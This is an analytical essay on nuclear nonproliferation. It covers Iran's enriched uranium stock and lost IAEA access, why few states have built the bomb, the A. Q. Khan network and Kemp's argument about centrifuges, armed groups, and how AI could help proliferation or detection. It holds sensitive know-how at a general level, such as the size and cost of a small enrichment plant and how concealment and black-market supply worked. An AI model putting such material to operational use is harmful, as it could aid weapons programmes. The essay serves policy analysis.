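Nuclear-armed states have retreated from disposing of fissile material. IPFM reports that the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. France has said it will reuse plutonium and uranium from retired weapons in new ones as needed. India and Pakistan are still producing fissile material for military use, Israel is believed to be producing plutonium, and North Korea has the capacity to make both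 plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing for years to explain nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. That day Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day and the visit never took place. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

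The IAEA estimates that on 13 June, just before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The other 8 kg, estimated from the plants' operating records, would contain less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. Iran also had 184.1 kg enriched to 20 percent and about 6 tonnes enriched to 5 percent.

The 60 percent stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits a warning by Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Grossi added that Iran did not have such a weapon. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

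The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September. Grossi told the agency's board (2025) that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution asking for a full account of the uranium. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped once more.

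In June 2026, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war and Grossi said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's meeting of 19 November. By then the agency had gone 17 months without its monthly checks at the affected sites.

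The Isfahan enrichment plant (IFEP) may be the most serious gap. The agency "does not know IFEP's exact location", its status, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA document that Reuters quoted on 13 November in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. In March, Grossi said the agency believed much of the 60 percent stock was there. Satellite pictures in February showed regular vehicle traffic at an entrance.

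The plant may be an empty hall, and Iran says it was also attacked. But if it works, or could soon work, even a small plant could finish enriching the 60 percent stock to weapons grade, because Iran has already done about 98 percent of the work needed. Under the revised design rule that Iran abandoned in 2021, the agency would have learned of the plant when Iran decided to build it.

Iran blames the attacks for the loss of access. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the attacks also led to the alleged non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that the agency sees no technical or safety reason that now keeps inspectors out, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

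The dates count against Baghaei's broader claim, since the board made its finding the day before the first bombs fell and Iran had cut back access in 2021. Iran has a stronger case on the enriched uranium. Inspectors had verified nearly all of the 60 percent stock until the attacks began, and lost track of it only afterwards. The attacks explain the gap in monitoring, but they are a weaker excuse for refusing inspections 17 months later.

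The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance, but the board put this off at meeting after meeting to give Iran time, as the resolution's sponsors acknowledge in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the council, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The council imposed sanctions after the previous referral, in 2006, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

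Inspections didn't stop Iran from building up a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but they let other governments know the size of that stock to within a few kilograms. Those governments had the early warning that safeguards are supposed to give, and then had to agree on how to respond.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which inspectors could not have done, and this has probably reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. But bombing a plant does not reverse the enrichment of uranium it has already produced, and nobody outside Iran has shown that the attacks destroyed the stock. In damaging the machines, the attackers lost a precise count of the material. Whether they gained time depends heavily on whether Iran still has a working enrichment plant, which is very hard to establish now that inspectors have lost access. Had there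 been no attack, Iran might have expelled the inspectors or rushed to build a bomb, so the case can't settle whether force or inspection works better.

Removing the uranium would avoid part of this problem, but it would require Iran's consent or a military operation to seize it. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a deal with the United States was feasible if the uranium stayed in Iran and Tehran could use it as it saw fit, as Europa Press reported in *Irán ve factible un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). A deal on those terms would again depend on inspectors, who would first have to find the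 uranium and work out how much of the June 2025 stock is left.

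## How far material controls explain why so few states have the bomb

Inspectors and suppliers can slow a weapons programme and sometimes expose it, but they may not be why only nine states have nuclear weapons, since most states may never have wanted them. Supply-side explanations are based on what states can get, and demand-side explanations on what they want. Early American forecasters reasoned mostly from supply, so the accuracy of their forecasts is a rough test of how much supply alone can explain.

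### The forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s

In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which as many as 25 nations had the weapons. There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975.

Kennedy's pessimism was common. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most were far too pessimistic. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, named 12 countries that could build plutonium weapons within five years. A month before Kennedy's press conference, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade.

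The alarm returned when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The NSC Under Secretaries Committee, a group of senior American officials, warned of a chain reaction that might involve ten more states. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975), which was not the agency's official view, listed ten that could conceivably explode a device by 1985: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain.

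| Forecast | States named | Had a bomb by the forecast's date | Ever built one |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 12 within 5 years | 2: France, China | 3: also India |
| McNamara, 1963 | 8 within 10 years | 2: China, Israel | 4: also India, South Africa |
| CIA study, 1975 | 10 by 1985 | 1: South Africa | 2: also Pakistan |

These forecasts were partly lists of states that could build a bomb, so their low score is less of a failure than it looks. Kennedy was also arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast described what might happen if the negotiations failed. The negotiations produced a partial ban that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed five years later, so Kennedy may have helped to prevent the spread of weapons he described.

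Yusuf blames the early forecasting errors on assuming that technology drove proliferation and neglecting intent. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. But Yusuf also found that every state that got the bomb had been on the forecasters' lists. Technical capacity was useful for identifying candidates, but it was a poor predictor of which ones would build a bomb.

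McNamara's memorandum also rated the candidates' motives, and those ratings proved somewhat more accurate. It rated China's motivation as high and Israel's as moderate to high, and of his eight states, only those two had a bomb ten years later. But Egypt scored as high as Israel and never built a bomb, while India and South Africa, whose motives seemed low or unclear, eventually did.

American officials disagreed about what would limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The CIA study held that nuclear materials and technology were already too widely available for safeguards to work. The *Special National Intelligence Assessment* (1975), issued the same month, agreed that many countries would be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1980s, but predicted that how many did so would depend mainly on politics. The small number of new nuclear states since then could mean that this prediction was right,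 or that controls worked better than the CIA study predicted, since suppliers tightened their rules in the years after India's test.

### The evidence that supply matters

The best statistical case that supply limits the spread of nuclear weapons comes from Kroenig (2009), *Importing the Bomb*, which examines why some states acquired them between 1945 and 2000 and others did not. States were more likely to get the bomb if they received "sensitive" nuclear assistance, which the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* defines as state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that make it. States above a certain level of industrial development were also more likely to get it. Kroenig concludes that differences between countries are best explained by their ability to get nuclear weapons, not their desire for them.

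Help from an experienced supplier saves a state design work and much of the trial and error, and it may cost little if the supplier has a strategic reason to give it. It can also let the state finish a plant before opponents organise any pressure. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design and trained its scientists, and by 1967 Israel could assemble a bomb. The Soviet Union helped China in a similar way from 1958 to 1960, and China helped Pakistan in the 1980s. The Soviet Union and China both refused Egypt's requests for help, and Egypt has no bomb.

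Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in Kroenig's period, but only three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. Selection is also a problem, because a state that badly wants the bomb will look harder for help. Kroenig found in earlier research that suppliers tend to help states that share an enemy with them, and a state with a dangerous enemy has a motive for the bomb. The statistical analysis controls for a range of such motives, but resolve is hard to measure. Egypt's case is ambiguous for the same reason, since it may have wanted the bomb less after it made peace with Israel in 1979, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty two years later.

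Fuhrmann (2009) extended the argument to civilian help in *Spreading Temptation*, finding that even training scientists or supplying research reactors makes a state more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. India's use of a Canadian reactor is an example. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) disputed the finding in *Correspondence*. The political scientist Nicholas Miller later challenged the wider belief that nuclear energy leads to weapons in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*. Miller accepts that a civilian programme adds technical capacity, but says it also draws attention to any secret weapons work alongside it and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

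Iraq shows how hard it can be for a state to build a bomb without a willing supplier. Israel bombed its main reactor in 1981. Kroenig recounts that over the next ten years Iraq tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used and the United States had largely abandoned after the war. The controls did not keep Iraq from trying, and for years inspectors missed what it was doing. But Iraq had spent billions of dollars and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, and United Nations inspectors then dismantled the programme.

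### The A. Q. Khan network

Libya instead bought its equipment on the black market. Its supplier, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. He copied centrifuge plans and returned to Pakistan in 1975. An international understanding to keep centrifuge technology secret, in effect since 1960 according to the National Security Archive, did not stop him. Khan's organisation then bought parts from companies in Europe and elsewhere, often ones too ordinary to appear on the export control lists of the time.

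The buyers later became sellers, sending equipment and designs from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. By the end, Khan's associates were making centrifuge parts at a workshop in Malaysia and forwarding them through trading companies in Dubai. Kroenig believes the Pakistani state made the transfers with Khan's help, but Pakistan's government has maintained that Khan acted without its authority.

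American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. They had penetrated his network deeply enough to follow a consignment from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and have it stopped in October 2003. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* shows Libya's centrifuge parts after they were delivered to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and spent the next five years under house arrest.

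This was the worst known breach of the export controls, and it lasted about 16 years. But Montgomery argues that it helped the customers much less than people usually assume, and may even have slowed them down. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen one, which took six years to complete. The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp estimates that countries that developed simple centrifuges themselves took two years on average.

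Khan himself said that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". They had bought incomplete plans and some used or broken parts for a poor machine. All the customers used the same parts, so investigators who recognised one programme's orders could recognise the others'. Their findings later helped in the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant, including with the Stuxnet computer virus.

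Montgomery calls the overall result a success for nonproliferation. That seems right for Libya, which had money and a supplier but got almost nothing usable, but it is too favourable a judgement for Iran, which built up its stock of highly enriched uranium in a programme that started from Khan's designs. North Korea also benefited from Khan's network. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although Khan's help contributed little to its first test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

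Khan's network evaded controls for years, but the controls still mattered. Because of them, his customers had to deal with middlemen and accept bad equipment, and intelligence services had a trail to follow. A state that makes its own parts leaves no such trail. MIT News reports that American intelligence on North Korea relied largely on counting its imports, on the assumption that the country could not organise advanced engineering at home.

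### Kemp's objection

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now make the parts for a basic 1960s centrifuge and build it without foreign help or any material that exporters can control. If so, export controls can no longer explain why so few states have the bomb.

Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes in about twenty countries and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technology had once been a real barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 of the countries succeeded with so few people and such modest means that many or most developing countries could arguably do the same today. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives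 a slightly different count, with 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities doing so without outside help.

Kemp argues that the centrifuge has stayed the same while the world's industry has improved. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

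American officials had anticipated this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a declassified report in which Union Carbide, a contractor to the commission, judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

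Kemp therefore wants governments to do more to reduce states' desire for the bomb, by easing the threats they face and making the weapons less prestigious. He would keep the export controls, which still limit the spread of more advanced centrifuges and other routes to bomb material, but he does not expect them to last forever.

The main reply is that the states able to build centrifuges have mostly not been the ones seeking the bomb. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the countries that have caused most concern, concludes that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit or questionable suppliers. Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden, which never built weapons, so his two-year average may be a poor guide to how long Libya would have needed. But a state that buys parts abroad may simply be in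 a hurry. Pakistan, for example, was already working on a simpler design when it switched to Khan's.

Kemp concedes that a state still needs to know how to run a research programme to build centrifuges, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. Export controls can make such weaknesses worse, because they leave a badly run programme with more problems to solve by itself. Kemp expects this to matter in only a small share of future cases. The share may be larger than he implies, since research that Montgomery cites found that most kinds of personal dictatorship pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

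Ten states have built nuclear weapons, but none made its first bomb with a centrifuge it had developed independently. Most used plutonium, and Pakistan, the only one that relied on centrifuges, had stolen plans. Kemp can plausibly answer that the states with the skill did not want the bomb, but the route he describes remains largely untested as a way for a determined state to get a weapon under sanctions and surveillance.

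### Why capable states have abstained

About two dozen countries have some nuclear latency, meaning they have much of what they would need to build a bomb but have not built one, according to Robichaud's essay in Asterisk. Lack of material cannot be what stops the most advanced of these, since Japan already owns tonnes of separated plutonium. Montgomery thinks a lack of clear motive did much to keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploring the idea, and stopped Brazil and Argentina somewhat further along.

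Many of these countries had an ally with nuclear weapons. American intelligence judged in 1960 that European states would resist building their own as long as American guarantees remained credible, and after 1974 Washington renewed its promises to allies in Europe and Asia that gave up the option. Guarantees alone are not enough, because Britain and France built arsenals while allied to the United States. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, finds alliances less useful against proliferation than many people suppose. They are better at discouraging a programme from starting than at stopping one. Once an ally has started, its economic or technological dependence on the United States is the most effective restraint.

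In the 1970s, South Korea was worried by American troop withdrawals, so it began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressured both governments, and the sale had been cancelled by early 1976. It's difficult to say whether supply or demand explains the outcome, since France withdrew the plant, but South Korea also accepted the loss because it needed the United States as an ally.

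There is less evidence that punishment has limited the spread of the bomb. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud calls the record of sanctions in hard cases mixed, but argues that the prospect of them deterred other states. That is likely but hard to confirm, because a state deterred early may leave no programme to study. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits penalties, treaties and American security commitments together with limiting proliferation, and questions whether they will keep working.

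The effect of norms is even harder to isolate. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government with no interest in the bomb gives up little by signing. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine members suspected of secret nuclear activities after joining, and says all but Iraq and Syria abandoned them well short of a weapon. That claim is hard to reconcile with North Korea, which joined in 1985 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, a treaty with inspections lets neighbours reassure each other, and Brazil and Argentina eventually accepted joint inspections.

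Another explanation is economic. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Kroenig summarises, argues that governments which depend on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would endanger both, while inward-looking governments have less to lose. This fits Libya and North Korea but fits the United States, Britain and France poorly, although those three built their weapons before any treaty prohibited it.

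All of these explanations depend partly on how hard fissile material is to produce. The states Robichaud describes weighed the benefits of a bomb against the drawbacks, and many of the drawbacks came from producing the material, which takes specialised plants and years of work and risks discovery. If Sweden could have made a bomb in a month for the price of a few aircraft, it might have decided differently. A slow programme also gives allies time to apply pressure and a government time to change its mind.

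Material controls explain only part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. They probably made the difference in a few cases, most clearly Libya and plausibly Iraq, whose governments many others particularly wanted to stop. They failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea. Many more states could have built a bomb but never did. For them, whether they wanted one explains more than controls do, though the difficulty of making the material was one influence on what they wanted.

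### Armed groups

Security guarantees and trade ties do little to restrain a group that has no territory to protect and no exports to lose. Al-Qaeda wanted a nuclear weapon and said so. According to the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda members in Sudan in the 1990s negotiated to buy what they believed was weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million. The group apparently paid and then discovered that the material was fake.

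In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan. According to George Tenet, then director of the CIA, one of them said getting the fissile material was the hardest part, and bin Laden asked what would come next if he already had it. There is no good evidence that he had any. Al-Qaeda lost its base in Afghanistan because of the American invasion that autumn.

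A group rich enough to afford Kemp's $20 million enrichment plant, as the cult Aum Shinrikyo was, would also need several tonnes of natural uranium for each bomb, a way to turn it into gas, and skilled staff who could work undisturbed at one site for years. Libya failed even with oil revenue, a national territory and Khan's catalogue.

That leaves theft or purchase, a possibility American intelligence raised in a 1974 estimate released to the National Security Archive. *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* in The Jordan Times points out that a group able to buy or steal material poses a greater threat than its own technical abilities would allow. No state is known to have given a group bomb material. A government that did so would lose control of how the weapon was used and might suffer retaliation for its use.

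The IAEA's trafficking database gives some idea of what has reached the black market. Governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993, most involving material that could never be used in a bomb. By 2019 the agency had counted about a dozen cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium and two in plutonium, excluding small plutonium sources used in instruments. Most of these cases involved only grams. The largest seizure, in St Petersburg in 1994, was just under 3 kg of highly enriched uranium, about a tenth of a significant quantity.

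These records include only cases that someone noticed and a government chose to report, so they can't show how much material is missing. But they are consistent with al-Qaeda's experience of a market with very little real material. Many of the known cases date from the 1990s, when nuclear sites were poorly guarded after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The claim about material therefore holds almost fully for armed groups. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo had the motive that most states lacked, and neither came close to getting enough material for a bomb, though two groups are a small sample. A group with the material would still have to build a working weapon, and nobody knows how many would fail, because none is known to have got that far. Keeping material from armed groups also depends more on guards and locks than on export rules, and a single large theft could give one group enough for a bomb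 however well the controls worked everywhere else.

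## Whether AI weakens the controls on nuclear material

AI could change how many actors can make the uranium-235 or plutonium for a bomb and how likely outsiders are to notice, though it does not change how much material a bomb needs. Of the six tests for a choke point, AI is therefore most likely to affect the small number of producers and the chance of detection.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes a contest between "proliferation-enabling" and "detection-enhancing" technologies. Proliferation-enabling technologies, such as AI models, simulation software and automated manufacturing, make it easier to build a bomb or to hide the effort. Detection-enhancing technologies, which range from better satellites to software that searches trade records, help outsiders find a secret programme. AI can serve either purpose, so its overall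 effect depends on which side puts it to use faster.

### Making the material

Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, surveyed specialists on every stage of a weapons programme, from research to delivery. Between 20 and 42 people, most of them from the United States and allied countries, answered each of the main nuclear questions. The respondents expected AI to help with simulation and design, and to some extent with running and troubleshooting industrial processes such as enrichment. Bajema and Zarka add that it could help a buyer manage suppliers or obtain goods covertly. But they conclude that AI offers "efficiency, not accessibility" in the nuclear case and doesn't significantly reduce a programme's overall cost or risk, because somebody still has to produce the uranium or plutonium.

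They give two main reasons for expecting modest effects. Machine learning needs relevant data, and governments keep much of the data on nuclear weapons secret. Nuclear work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. On this view, AI helps most where people already have expertise. Many of the experts thought that a group that needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't act on the answers.

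Bajema and Zarka emphasize that public AI models tend to invent plausible falsehoods, but this point is weaker now because models have improved a good deal since their survey. The need for a plant and people who can run it has changed less, although Bajema and Zarka expect robots to take over more hands-on work eventually.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, collected more worried opinions. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) considered the most serious proliferation concern to be that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could ease access to bomb material, especially through secret enrichment. They interviewed 32 specialists, including R. Scott Kemp. Several thought AI could make specialist knowledge easier to obtain, help a research programme avoid dead ends, or even uncover new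 methods of enrichment. Interviewees also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. NTI sought a range of opinion rather than a consensus, so the interviews are better evidence that informed people worry about AI easing access to bomb material than of how likely that is.

The possibility of new methods is the hardest to assess. In *AI and atoms*, He and Degtyarev (2023) argued that techniques that factories already used to predict equipment failures and tune production could also make enrichment and reprocessing more efficient. They thought automated discovery would eventually matter more, but found few applications ready for use. AI has become much better at research since 2023, so their assessment of automated discovery is the part most likely to be out of date.

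AI cannot supply the fissile material a bomb needs, but it could supply some of the expertise needed to produce it. Most states lack a working enrichment plant, and building one depends largely on engineering skill. Better engineering help could reduce the number of failed designs and the staff required. Automated manufacturing could let a state make parts that it now has to import, which would also leave fewer suspicious orders for intelligence services to find. However, Bajema and Zarka's respondents expected only incremental gains from 3D printing and robotics, and doubted that either would help much with the most specialised parts.

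If Kemp is right that nearly all states could already build a basic centrifuge, AI adds little for the competent ones, but it could matter more to a government like Libya's, which had a supplier but too few trained people. Montgomery doubts that such states would manage to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog answer that AI is different because it is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations.

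The comparison is loose. Ukraine's hobbyists already knew how to fly drones, whereas people who use AI in an office have no experience of running centrifuges. An AI adviser might have identified what was missing from Libya's crates of parts, but it could not have supplied a trained workforce or a government able to manage one.

### Finding a hidden programme

AI also gives inspectors and intelligence services new ways to search for secret nuclear sites. Commercial satellites now provide high-resolution images every day, and software can scan them for changes. Infrared sensors can detect heat from nuclear plants. Allison and Herzog report early promise in combining such sensors with AI, but say that automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their sites. AI will probably help more in finding secret reactors than secret enrichment plants, which are harder to find because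 centrifuge plants give off so little heat.

Trade records are more promising. In 2019 and 2020 NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, used machine learning to search public data for risky nuclear trade. According to Shaw and colleagues, the software identified twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual searches. It produced 50 new leads from more than four million records. The summary doesn't say how many of them led to a real violation, but 50 is few enough for a small team to check each one.

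This kind of search works best against states that buy abroad, as Khan's customers did, and AI-assisted manufacturing could reduce the number that need to. The gains in trade analysis therefore depend partly on how much AI helps states make what they would otherwise import.

Shaw and colleagues also describe a search done mostly by hand. In 2013 North Korea released a propaganda video that showed the inside of a plant for assembling missile launch vehicles. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, and his team used the unusual placement of the windows to build a three-dimensional model of the building with free software. They narrowed the search with defectors' accounts and other public sources, then found two plausible buildings in satellite pictures. Shaw and colleagues think AI could eventually automate parts of such work, including the search for matching images. AI would still need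 a clue to start from, and a government hiding an enrichment plant has good reason not to film it.

The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, where software can flag unusual events in camera footage. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. Detecting a test comes too late for controls on material, because a state that tests a device already has enough material for at least one.

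Better analysis cannot make up for inspectors' loss of access to nuclear sites. More software would help the IAEA analyze satellite pictures of the tunnels at Isfahan, but only an inspection could establish whether the tunnels contain a working enrichment plant.

Allison and Herzog are more worried about the pace of adoption. Companies improve AI continuously because customers pay for it, whereas detection has tended to improve in jumps, often after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol, and the exposure of Khan's network led to better analysis of trade and shipping. A promising method can sit unused for years while governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrecy, or the agency checks that it works.

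### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog built a simple mathematical model of what this difference in pace could do. It scores the ability to hide a weapons programme at 20 today and the ability to find one at 50. The hiding score grows quickly at first and then levels off towards 120, a ceiling that represents physical limits such as how much material a plant can process. The finding score rises in steps. When the scores are equal, a secret programme has a roughly even chance of being discovered. That chance never falls below 10 percent, however far the hiding score exceeds the finding score.

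The model also includes the rate at which states start secret weapons programmes. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 percent chance per year of starting one, or 5 percent together. Multiplying this combined rate by the chance that a programme escapes discovery, and adding up over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected programmes, R. The probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ, so an R of 0.40, for example, gives 33 percent.

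The model runs tested three rates of growth in the ability to hide, each with ordinary detection upgrades (5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7) and with a much larger "moonshot" (12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6). In some runs, states could also try up to four times as often once hiding was far ahead of detection. The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

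| Initial doubling time of the hiding score | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months ("limited AI") | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months ("disruptive AI") | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months ("transformative AI") | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection can contain the risk if AI improves concealment at a moderate pace. When concealment improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. If the hiding score doubles faster than about every eight months, they expect more from export controls, restrictions on AI models and efforts to reduce states' desire for nuclear weapons.

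They present the model as a way of organising the problem, and it would be a mistake to read the percentages as forecasts. The moonshot fails in the fastest scenario largely because of the scores they chose. The moonshot raises the finding score to 82 at most, while the hiding score rises towards 120. Under the model's formulas, hiding overtakes finding after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and about 17 months with the moonshot, a four-month delay that makes little difference over a decade.

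The 76 percent figure depends heavily on what the model assumes states want. With a fixed 5 percent chance of an attempt each year, the total could not exceed 36 percent, even if hiding were as easy as the model allows from the first day. The rest comes from assuming that states try more often when they expect to get away with it. That is plausible, but the record of capable states that never built a bomb suggests that opportunity alone is often not enough to make a state try.

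The model's starting assumptions about inspectors are also optimistic. With scores of 20 and 50, discovery is almost certain today under the formula, although Allison and Herzog say they fitted it to a detection target of about 90 percent. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme for years. The model counts an undetected programme as a failure whether or not it produces a bomb.

The model's largest assumption is its growth rate, a seven-month figure based on how quickly some AI capabilities were doubling in 2025. AI has continued to advance rapidly, but an AI system that is twice as good at engineering problems doesn't make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide, since the plant still needs a building, a supply of uranium and people who keep quiet. The model shows what would follow if AI made concealment much easier, but the expert surveys, though limited, are better evidence of whether it will.

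### How AI developers rate the nuclear risk

The companies that build the most capable models have generally ranked nuclear weapons below biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's weapons safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, and that it gives priority to testing for biological threats because they could do more harm. It adds that building a working nuclear weapon takes considerable expertise and classified information, and that there are "significant physical barriers to success, like access to fissile material". The examples in the framework's upper two risk tiers for weapons come from biology and chemistry.

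OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* likewise lists nuclear and radiological risks as a research subject that does not yet meet the criteria for regular tracking. Cyber risk, by contrast, has grown. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release.

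Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, appears to have shifted its emphasis in a similar way. In 2025 it set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 safety policy, describes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

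The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that the main bottleneck is access to high-quality nuclear material "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". The forum's partner in the workshops, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also published Bajema and Zarka's study, so the agreement between the two publications is not entirely independent.

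The companies' low rating is reasonable, but it rests partly on judgement without tests. OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and the forum says secrecy makes it hard for developers to design good evaluations. Developers also have a commercial interest in finding that a risk needs no further restrictions. The companies' reasoning is strongest for an individual or a small group, who could not build an enrichment plant however good the advice. It is weaker for a state that already has uranium, engineers and a partly working programme.

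It also leaves out theft, which would let a group skip production. The forum's experts ranked theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage of nuclear sites as the worst outcomes at civilian facilities. They thought AI might help attackers piece together public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive its staff. The forum therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the sites may be more useful than concentrating on the information about nuclear weapons in AI models.

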